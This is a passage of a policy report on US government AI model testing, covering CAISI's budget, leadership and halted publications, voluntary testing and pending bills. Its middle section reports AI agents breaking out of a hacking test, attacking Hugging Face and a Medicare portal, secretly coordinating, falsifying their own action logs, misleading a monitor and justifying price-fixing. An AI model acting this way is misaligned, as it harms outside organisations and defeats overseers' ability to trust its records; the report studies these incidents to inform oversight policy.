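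He was most likely thinking of how the White House had handled Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that went only to selected partners. That spring, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had asked Anthropic not to expand access. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, officials seemed to worry that the model's hacking skills might get into the wrong hands, and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve both the government and more customers. The second worry is about the government's own access as a customer and has little to do with whether the model was safe to share.

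Hashim wrote at the time that the White House had no specific authority to block the model and no concrete threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but that could have worsened its already bad relationship with the government. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

Several later events support part of this description. Officials have approved the partners that get early access to covered models, and they asked OpenAI and Anthropic to make British testers wait. The Fable 5 directive also showed what could happen when officials were unhappy with a model already on sale.

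None of this confirms that a developer needs approval to release a model to the public, and Executive Order 14409 doesn't require it. The limits on Mythos Preview also loosened. Anthropic said on 2 June that it had given access to another 150 organisations (Fortune, 2026). Either the White House had changed its mind or Anthropic had gone ahead anyway, and both are hard to reconcile with a strict licence. Tam's summary in late November still described the federal safeguards as voluntary.

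Hashim's remark is therefore accurate about who gets early access to the strongest cyber models, but the evidence does not support it as a description of how all frontier models reach the public.

### Cooperation or control

One reason to see the system as real cooperation is that some of what companies share would be hard to require by law. A law could require access to a model, but Anthropic also gave government testers internal documents and close contact with its staff. Companies under a legal duty might share only the minimum and have lawyers check every answer.

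Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed Executive Order 14409 on the day Trump signed it, but their praise is weak evidence that they take part voluntarily, because they would have had little to gain by criticising the order in public. The participation of all five leading developers doesn't settle the question either, since they would take part whether they found the tests useful or were afraid to refuse.

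Tech Policy Press reported criticism of the order from opposite sides. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, said it was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had opposed Biden's reporting rule, wrote of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and feared that officials would use such open-ended orders to control much more than security.

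Sanders and Thierer can both be right. The government has little power to find out whether a model is dangerous, since a company can decline a test or release a model before the test is over. But it has strong powers to punish or restrict companies under export and defence contracting laws that Congress didn't write with AI testing in mind. Officials could therefore deal harshly with a company that cooperates fully while having no power over one that quietly avoids a test.

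The secrecy of the August framework makes it harder to tell how much pressure companies are under. If a company refused a test and faced no consequences, that would be good evidence that the system is voluntary. But companies don't have to reveal whether they take part, so the public might never learn of a refusal or how officials responded. In Britain, outsiders at least know that Anthropic decided not to share Mythos 5.1 and that talks continued.

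Smaller developers are the most vulnerable to informal control. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they were already unhappy in August that the rules were private. Anthropic had the resources to sue the Pentagon and withstand an interruption to its newest product. A start-up with one model might not survive 18 days without it, so it would be more likely to do whatever an official suggested.

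Safety advocates worry more that companies have too much freedom than that the government does. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders to ask for mandatory, independent audits and standards set by the government. They accepted that voluntary agreements had made some progress but said that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Anthropic has also called for a statutory process, but because it worries that officials have too much discretion.

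On the available evidence, testing is mostly voluntary, but access to the strongest models is partly under informal government control. The law allows a company to refuse a test, its agreement probably does too, and nobody has shown that the government punished a company for refusing. But officials have influenced who received Mythos Preview, cleared partners for covered models, and restricted Fable 5 by order. They published no criteria for these decisions, and a company that disagreed would have had no clear way to appeal.

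In the spring of 2026, defenders of the administration could fairly argue that Mythos Preview was an emergency and that officials had to act before any rules existed. That argument became weaker in August, when the White House had a finished framework and chose not to publish it. Hashim thought government involvement in such decisions was not necessarily bad, since he didn't want private companies alone to control dangerous capabilities. He objected to the lack of rules, and warned Trump's supporters that they would like this much discretion less if a Democrat won the presidency in 2028.

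## Does CAISI have the money, leadership and independence to do the work?

On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISI had $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent director. The centre had also stopped publishing its research. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Letters from members of Congress, Commerce Department statements and other news reports support most of this account, though it slightly understates CAISI's budget and dates Congress's first questions too late. The White House claim is the least certain because it rests on two former officials who spoke anonymously.

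### Money

The $10 million is what Congress appropriates. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the year's funding at about $15 million, which included half of a $10 million loan spread over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' technology projects. Transformer estimated that the UK AI Security Institute had almost six times as much money as CAISI, while AP's figure implies eight times. Both put the British budget at between $80 million and $90 million, so the two estimates agree if AP left out the loan.

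A two-year loan is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff. If CAISI has to repay it from its own appropriation, it will also have less to spend in later years. Bills before Congress would raise the budget, but none had passed by December.

By May 2026 CAISI was completing about two evaluations a month. If it spent its whole appropriation on them, it would have roughly $400,000 for each, but it also has to pay for guidance, standards work and coordination with other agencies.

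Testing is also becoming more laborious. Sayash Kapoor, who is about to join the University of California, Berkeley, gave AP the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether the booking was right, but an agent can make a serious mistake along the way and still book the right flight, so testers have to examine every step. CAISI has a tool that searches records for cheating, but its staff still confirm the cases it finds by hand.

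In April, some House members lobbied for the centre in a letter on the 2027 budget. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) links support for NIST and CAISI to the AI Action Plan and calls NIST a "trusted and impartial leader" in technical standards. But money that Congress appropriates may not be spent. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* reports that the administration appears to be withholding science funds at several agencies, and that Democrats want to write stricter spending instructions into law.

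Transformer described CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington and named Paul Christiano, who previously led work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions. He was still CAISI's "head of AI safety" in July, a year after the centre dropped "safety" from its name. But the British institute had more than three times as many staff, and AP reported departures from CAISI in November.

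### Leadership

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026 and held the job for four days. AP wrote that he was fired, while Hindustan Times reported that the White House abruptly asked him to resign. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, attributes his departure to the White House's discovery that he had worked for Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon over its contract.

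A government could reasonably worry about a director judging his former employer's models, but it would normally keep him out of decisions about that company. Christiano had also come from a company that CAISI tests, and he kept his job. He was less senior than Burns, but the difference in treatment suggests that the White House objected to Anthropic in particular.

Chris Fall took over later that month. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and was advising the deputy commerce secretary before he came to CAISI. Commerce confirmed his resignation on 20 July, after three months. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official said the appointment had been interim from the start. That makes Fall's departure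 less alarming, but it also means Burns was the only director since April whom Commerce may have intended to keep.

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head of CAISI. He had spent several weeks assessing candidates for the permanent job, but it was still vacant in November. Raman has more authority than a CAISI director would and can argue for the centre directly to the Commerce Secretary, but he also has to run the rest of NIST.

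CAISI's staff did at least part of their testing of Moonshot's Kimi K3 while their director, Fall, was leaving. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that Moonshot released the model on the Friday before Fall's resignation became public. CAISI and the British institute tested it within a week of its release.

It is less clear whether anyone acts on the staff's findings. Transformer reports that Fall received a briefing on the technical capabilities of the Anthropic model that Commerce restricted in June, and that his office seems to have tested it days before it went offline. The evaluations apparently had little effect on the decision, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Sacks and several business leaders had more influence.

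NDTV also noted that CAISI was not a participant in GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws, though Commerce was. This is weaker evidence, because Commerce could contribute through another part of NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database.

### The second renaming

On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord, Trump signed an executive order on the term "super intelligence". *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState, says the order mandates the term and quotes its opening. Trump argues that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when scientists coined "artificial intelligence", and increasingly represent a new era.

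CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in the weeks that followed. The exact date is uncertain, but members of Congress still used the old name in August, and AP wrote on 8 November that the centre had that name "until recently". NIST last edited its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence*, the day after the order. The page still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework", so NIST did not rename everything at once.

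The National Science Foundation adopted the term too, as NSF's *Super Intelligence* shows. The 2025 renaming singled out one institute and removed a word that Republicans disliked. The new renaming applied across the government, so it is weak evidence of what the White House thinks of CAISI. The new term may still mislead readers, since researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people in almost every field, while CAISI tests the models that companies are selling now or are about to release.

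### When publication stopped

CAISI stopped publishing in stages. NIST published its scores for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and appears to have released no comparable report on an American model since then. CAISI last published censorship results in December 2025, for Kimi K2 Thinking. In June 2026, within about a week of Executive Order 14409, CAISI was reportedly told to stop publishing assessments while the government put the order into effect. It still published evaluations of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, but seems to have published none between then and AP's report in November.

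This sequence doesn't fit the reported reason for the halt very well. Officials finished the order's testing framework by 1 August, so the case for a temporary halt should have weakened just as publication stopped. Fall's departure may have left nobody with the time or standing to get reports published. CAISI may also have moved more of its work into classified reviews, or officials may have extended the halt without announcing it.

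On 26 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about the reported halt in CAISI's publishing (Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), though AP dated Congress's questions to August. On 30 June, his office presented publication as a way to keep America's competitive edge (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask about the lack of a permanent director and the end of CAISI's reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna 2026). According to *Khanna Raises Alarm* (House Select Committee on the CCP 2026), he objected that CAISI had left propaganda and censorship out of its latest work, which is a narrower complaint than the one in AP's summary. None of the three evaluations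 published in 2026 includes censorship results, which supports his objection.

Budd and Khanna, who belong to different parties, both defended CAISI's publications as useful in the competition with China. Neither appears to have received a public answer. In November, AP put specific questions about the centre to the White House, which responded with a general statement about the Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science and technology advisers.

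On 3 August, five Senate Democrats asked for an unclassified explanation, within 30 days, of how the administration decides to limit access to advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The framework that might have contained part of that explanation was still secret in November.

*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported on 27 July that NIST had opened another testing programme, AI Technology Evaluation, which would use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. The programme is closer to the measurement work that Kratsios wanted from NIST than to CAISI's search for dangerous capabilities, and it would not replace CAISI's security reports.

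### The British institute

The two institutes began as partners with similar jobs, and neither can order a company to do anything. They now differ mainly in resources and in how much they publish.

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 | About $80–90 million a year, judging by press comparisons |
| Staff | Under a third of the British number; departures reported by November 2026 | More than three times CAISI's number |
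| Director | Acting since July 2026; also runs NIST | Henry de Zoete in September 2026, after an interim director appointed a year earlier |
| Publications | Five evaluations of Chinese models, September 2025 to July 2026; none found since | Results on American and Chinese models, including Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 |
| Legal footing | No statute of its own; voluntary agreements; no regulatory powers | Part of the technology ministry; no direct regulatory powers |
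| Link to the head of government | Informal reporting to a White House office, according to two former officials | Chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI |

The British institute has up to twice as much to spend per employee as CAISI. Some of that money may go to outside researchers, since the institute has offered grants.

Transformer found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several weaknesses that British testers discovered and none from CAISI. This doesn't prove that CAISI found nothing. Its findings may be classified, or the companies may have been more cautious about publishing what an American agency told them. In 2025, OpenAI did publish an account of the flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent.

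Britain's testing institute has also had an interim director, so a temporary appointment doesn't have to severely weaken such an institute. The British institute's advantage may come more from its connections. Transformer judged that it has more influence across government than CAISI, contributing to regulation and working with the National Cyber Security Centre. The interim director it appointed in 2025 came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. CAISI has comparable partners through the TRAINS Taskforce, but in June the president gave the NSA and other agencies the leading role in testing the strongest cyber models.

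### Independence from the companies

OpenAI is one of CAISI's strongest supporters. When it called for more resources for the centre in June, its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that CAISI was capable of sophisticated testing and had good relationships with the leading companies. This support is some evidence that CAISI's testers are competent, but it is also what one would expect from a company that prefers a familiar partner to security agencies that might delay its releases.

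The companies are also promoting private evaluators. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in AP's report what role that leaves for government testing. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an independent, industry-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms police themselves. NDTV observed that CAISI is already responsible for the work such a body would do.

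AP noted that companies can limit private evaluators' access or stop using them. Companies can do the same to CAISI because its agreements are voluntary. A government tester has advantages such as public funding and access to classified knowledge, but these are worth less if it cannot publish what it finds.

### The White House link

Formally, CAISI's director answers to the head of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary. An informal reporting line to the White House would bypass both. AP did not name the White House office, but the choice matters because Cairncross's office had told CAISI to stop publishing, and Kratsios, who runs the science office, had said in 2025 that NIST should get out of evaluating model safety. Another possibility is the Super Intelligence Force, which is to oversee the government's dealings with companies that develop advanced AI, according to Republic World's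 *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force*. CAISI is supposed to be industry's main contact.

Supporters of the arrangement told AP that it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI's marginal role in the June export decision gives their argument some force, since even an independent tester does little good if nobody consults it. The British example also supports them, because the institute there still publishes critical results about American models even though its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister. But Leung's two roles are public, whereas outsiders know of CAISI's arrangement only through former officials who were afraid to be named.

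Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, sees a wider effort to treat model safety as a national-security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy. The White House has intervened in CAISI at least three times, by removing Burns, taking down the announcement of the May agreements and stopping the reports. There is no public evidence that anyone changed a test result.

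They also did not all favour industry. OpenAI wanted CAISI to keep its power, and the officials who halted its reports wanted more attention to security. Burns's removal looks like hostility to one company. Political pressure could therefore lead CAISI to withhold a bad result for a favoured developer or publicise one for a developer that has quarrelled with the administration.

More money alone would not settle which view is right, because the White House could enlarge the centre and control its findings at the same time. Three other kinds of evidence would be more useful:

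- **Results from two governments.** If the British institute repeatedly reported serious flaws in American models that CAISI had also tested but left out of its published reports, that would suggest muting. A similar record from both institutes would count against it.
- **Records of changes.** CAISI could announce each evaluation when it begins and keep the drafts. Removing instructions that would help an attacker is ordinary security practice, but softening a conclusion or shelving a report with no sensitive details in it is not.
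- **Use in decisions.** If officials cited CAISI's findings the next time they restricted or cleared a model, the link would be giving the centre influence. The case would be stronger if the findings sometimes went against what the White House wanted.

Outsiders cannot apply the first of these tests while CAISI publishes nothing, and the other two require records that the executive branch holds. Congress is better placed to get those records. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, is due to take over the House Science Committee, which oversees federal science agencies. She told FedScoop that she wants to restore scientific integrity across those agencies, and she named AI as one of her priorities for legislation.

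## Which risks does security-focused testing miss?

Government testing of American models is mostly about what a hostile person could do with them, from cyberattacks and weapons to jailbreaks and hijacked agents. CAISI's mandate on foreign models adds hidden backdoors. Other risks need no hostile person at all:

- An agent that a developer is training or testing does something nobody authorised.
- A company keeps a powerful model for its own use, so no release date ever prompts a test.
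- A model misleads the people checking it, or explains away signs that it should stop.
- A product harms ordinary people, for example by mishandling their data or treating them unfairly.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. The models were American, and nobody had told them to attack those organisations.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

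Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face. They were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model was mainly responsible. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, took part with reduced safeguards.

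OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring system would check their methods. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The scoring system did not check methods, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

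A test tied to release would not have covered the main model, because OpenAI never meant to release it. The 30 days of access under Executive Order 14409 also depend on a planned release. CAISI could have tested the model under its agreement with OpenAI, but only if OpenAI had offered it. Outsiders may never see companies' strongest models. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

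Even with access, CAISI might have learned only that the model was good at hacking. A cyber benchmark measures whether a model can break into its assigned target, but the danger here was that agents attacked a company outside their task. OpenAI later found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions, so testing only the finished product would have made the problem look much rarer than it was in the laboratory. METR reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, so a tester who ran a few agents in isolation would not have seen hundreds of them cooperate.

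Government testers can notice unauthorised behaviour if they examine what a model does as well as its score. In one UK AI Security Institute test, GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with real outside services that it did not need for the task. OpenAI reports that the institute judged these actions unsanctioned. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute also reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which made those actions possible.

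OpenAI had the best chance to prevent the break-in. In late May, its staff saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged activity that responders traced to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight to spot this kind of behaviour.

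### What Anthropic found when it looked

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic began to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which a model got into a real organisation's systems. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the tests had left a connection open. Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

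The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, told the company in a letter that nothing in its response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, which had gone unnoticed for at least six months.

All four happened during cyber evaluations of the kind Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. A government test run after the company's own would have come too late to prevent them, and a government test with the same set-up mistake could have caused similar harm.

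In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend. After a longer investigation, it changed its mind and described two problems in the models themselves. They tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real and were willing to do harm to complete a task. When researchers reran Mythos 5 with stronger clues that it was on the real internet, its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

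It is unclear whether this counts as deception. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, and its stated reasoning misled one of Anthropic's new monitors into treating the attack as a simulation. But Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, and its analysis of the model's internal workings only weakly suggested that the model doubted its own claims.

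METR found that OpenAI's agents had studied ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records it evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. Evaluators, including CAISI, rely on such records to detect cheating. A model that can alter them could hide cheating during a test, even if its score were accurate.

Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal how serious the problem was. The company had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved without going beyond the permitted targets. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Its newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

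Making tests safer can also make them less revealing. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that tasks are solvable and to tell the model exactly what it may attack. These precautions should prevent accidents, but models misbehaved partly because their tasks were impossible and their instructions vague. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they used during the attack. Testers therefore need some tasks with no permitted solution, run in an environment the model can't leave.

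### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian government health institute. It then broke into a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. Nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or personal information.

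The model was unreleased, and OpenAI said the breach happened while it was evaluating the model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A government test shortly before release would have come after the harm, though it could still have warned of the model's tendency to behave this way. A hacking benchmark would not have been the right test, because the agent had an ordinary research task. Testers would have had to give it a task like that and watch what it did when it could not find an answer.

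OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an address for tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next day. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without that email.

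By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day on computing to search its records for more. At that rate, CAISI's annual appropriation of $10 million would last about 20 days. CAISI could not afford to do this search for even one company, so the government depends on developers to look for incidents and report them.

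### Harm to ordinary people

Security-focused testing misses some harms, such as privacy violations, because they don't involve an attack. Digital Watch's *OpenAI found non-compliant in Canadian ChatGPT privacy probe* reports on an investigation by Canadian regulators into the models behind early versions of ChatGPT. The regulators accepted that OpenAI had a legitimate purpose but found that it had collected too much personal information from websites and other sources to train the models. Testing the finished models for dangerous capabilities would not have revealed this, because the problem was how OpenAI had gathered the data.

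A model's behavior can also harm consumers or bystanders. Anthropic's safety documents describe a business simulation in which Claude Fable 5 justified taking part in price-fixing, which it had earlier called unethical. The Associated Press reported that an AI agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. An error like that could put an innocent person under suspicion, and a model could make it without any skill at hacking or biology.

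CAISI does not have to examine all of this, since it is a small office and privacy, consumer protection and discrimination have their own laws and agencies. But the Trump administration did not name an office to take over the fairness work that CAISI dropped in 2025.

### Can the security frame stretch?

Defenders of the current approach can argue that "security" is a flexible category, since officials quickly treated uncontrolled agents as a security problem. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI's disclosure, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, presented the Hugging Face attack to businesses and government as an example of the risks of increasingly capable agents. In the United States, the White House used its September accord to ask companies for controls on models that misbehave. The AI Action Plan had already called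 for research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they reach their outputs, which DARPA is now funding. CAISI had also asked companies about risks from models that no attacker has tampered with.

This argument works well for agents that break into computers, since the victim suffers much the same damage whoever gave the order. It works less well for models that mislead their testers, unless the deception leads to something that looks like an attack, and it does not work for price-fixing or for training on too much personal data. DARPA's programme could improve methods for testing control, but it funds university research and does not check companies' models.

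Treating a problem as a security matter also affects who hears about it. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, handled the breach as a cyber incident and informed the Signals Directorate within five days of OpenAI's email. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which studies AI behaviour, heard four days later, after a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had told it.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the administration's reliance on secrecy and executive discretion overshadows the risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He sees that reliance in the choice of Jay Clayton and Emil Michael for the Super Intelligence Force, and thinks decisions of such importance "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

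The Force's membership only partly supports his argument. Its leaders also include Andrew Ferguson, whose Federal Trade Commission enforces consumer-protection law, though the Action Plan called for the agency to burden innovation less. Security testing didn't displace published tests of bias either, since the 2024 exercises included none.

Toh's point about secrecy is stronger, and it weakens the argument that national security can be defined broadly enough to cover other risks. If officials treat more risks as national security matters, they will probably handle more of them in private. The Medicare case suggests that other governments do this too. An Australian cybersecurity official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. The public learned this because a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and messages at a senator's request.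 The US government has withheld its records on the voluntary testing framework.

### Where the gaps come from

The incidents expose several weaknesses, and a broader definition of security would fix only some of them.

| What testing missed | Main cause | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that broke into other organisations' systems | Testing only before release | Tests that measure skill at hacking more than restraint |
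| Powerful models kept for internal use | Testing only before release | No duty to tell the government that they exist |
| Models that mislead testers or explain away warning signs | Security frame | Immature test methods |
| Harm to privacy, consumers and civil rights | Security frame | No other office assigned to the dropped fairness work |
| Incidents that companies reported late or not at all | Voluntariness | No agreed standard for reporting |

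The timing of tests matters most for the break-ins. If CAISI had tested models for unauthorised behaviour only before release, it might have warned companies about GPT-5.6 Sol or Mythos 5, but it would have missed OpenAI's research model and tested the model in the Medicare case too late. Checks during training, and on models used only inside a company, would cover both cases.

The lack of compulsory rules matters most after something goes wrong. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not disclose an earlier case, in which a group of its agents hijacked a German wiki, until Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them. The company also said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears in training, evaluation or use, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI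 acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI would welcome compulsory reporting in Australia.

Outside investigators also work on the company's terms. OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand unredacted records and invited it back twice, but it set the dates that METR could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it admitted that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether a company's training encouraged the behaviour. It acknowledges that a full investigation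 could take weeks or months, possibly longer than the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows for testing.

Some of the difficulty would remain even if testing were compulsory, continuous and covered every kind of risk. In Anthropic's new exercise, its models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic can't be sure how often the same models would take such actions on the real internet.

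## Would Congress make testing mandatory?

Members of Congress have introduced several bills that would require AI developers to accept outside testing or emergency controls, but none had become law by early December 2026. Some of the bills would have a federal agency do the testing, while the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to hire private assessors.

| | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) |
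|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Lieu (D), Moran (R) |
| Tester | Department of Energy | NSA | Private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department | None |
| Models | Over 10^26 operations in training | Foundation models covered by Commerce rules | Over 10^26 operations in training, with more duties for bigger developers | Over $100 million in training compute and at least $500 million in revenue the year before |
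| Trigger | Deployment | First release, or release after a substantial modification | Continuous for the biggest developers | A serious incident outside testing |
| Power to stop a model | No deployment unless the developer complies | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations | Commerce can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown |
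| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | MeriTalk mentions none | Up to $1 million a day per violation, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |
| Status | Introduced in 2025 | Introduced on 10 November 2026; in two House committees | Introduced on 23 July 2026; Trahan is rewriting it | Introduced on 23 July 2026; in the Homeland Security Committee |

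### Tests by the Department of Energy

Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut wrote the oldest of these bills. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme, with some tests classified. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to hand over code, training data, model weights and design details on request. The department would look for the usual security risks, signs that a model could escape human control or scheme against its operators, and threats to civil liberties and competition. CAISI's security tests tend to miss several of these risks.

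The US Senate text bars developers from deploying a model unless they comply with these duties. It appears to require them to take the test but not to pass it. A developer could apparently still release a model with alarming results, though the department would have those results and would have to use what it learned to propose a permanent system of oversight. The fine starts at $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which a company that spends billions on a model might be willing to pay.

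### A compulsory version of the June order

The American AI Security Act is the closest mandatory counterpart to Executive Order 14409, the June order under which developers may choose to give the government up to 30 days of access to their models. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced the bill in September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. It would require developers to give the NSA their models, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would check whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, whereas the executive order covers only cyber risks.

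MeriTalk reports that the review would last 30 days and could be extended once by another 30. If a developer gave the NSA a model on 1 April 2027 and the review began that day, even an extended review would end before a planned release on 1 June.

- **The NSA finishes by 1 May and has no recommendations.** The developer can release the model a month earlier than planned.
- **The NSA recommends stronger filters against hacking requests.** The developer would generally have to add them before release.
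- **The NSA needs longer.** It extends the review to 31 May.
- **The NSA still hasn't finished on 31 May.** The developer can release the model the next day, even if the testers suspect a serious problem.

Under the June order, the same developer could give the government two days or skip the review. The bill would make it wait for up to 60 days, but it would know when the wait ended. American merger law similarly requires companies to notify the government of a large merger and wait, but lets them go ahead if officials don't act in time.

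The deadline prevents the NSA from delaying a release indefinitely, but it also makes the review only as thorough as the NSA's capacity allows. Developers release new versions often, and each "substantial modification" would start another review. If the NSA had too few testers, developers could legally release models it hadn't reviewed. Barring release until the NSA had finished would avoid this but would be much closer to requiring a licence.

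The bill would also make decisions about which models are covered more open. The June order leaves them to a classified process, but the bill would require the Commerce Department to write regulations for covered models. Agencies normally publish their regulations, so a company could probably work out whether its model was covered.

The bill would not have applied to the unreleased model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, because the NSA would review a model only when its developer planned to release it.

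### The FRONTIER Act and private assessors

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It grew out of a broader draft they had released in June, the Great American AI Act. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels of duties:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when it releases it, and must report critical safety incidents.
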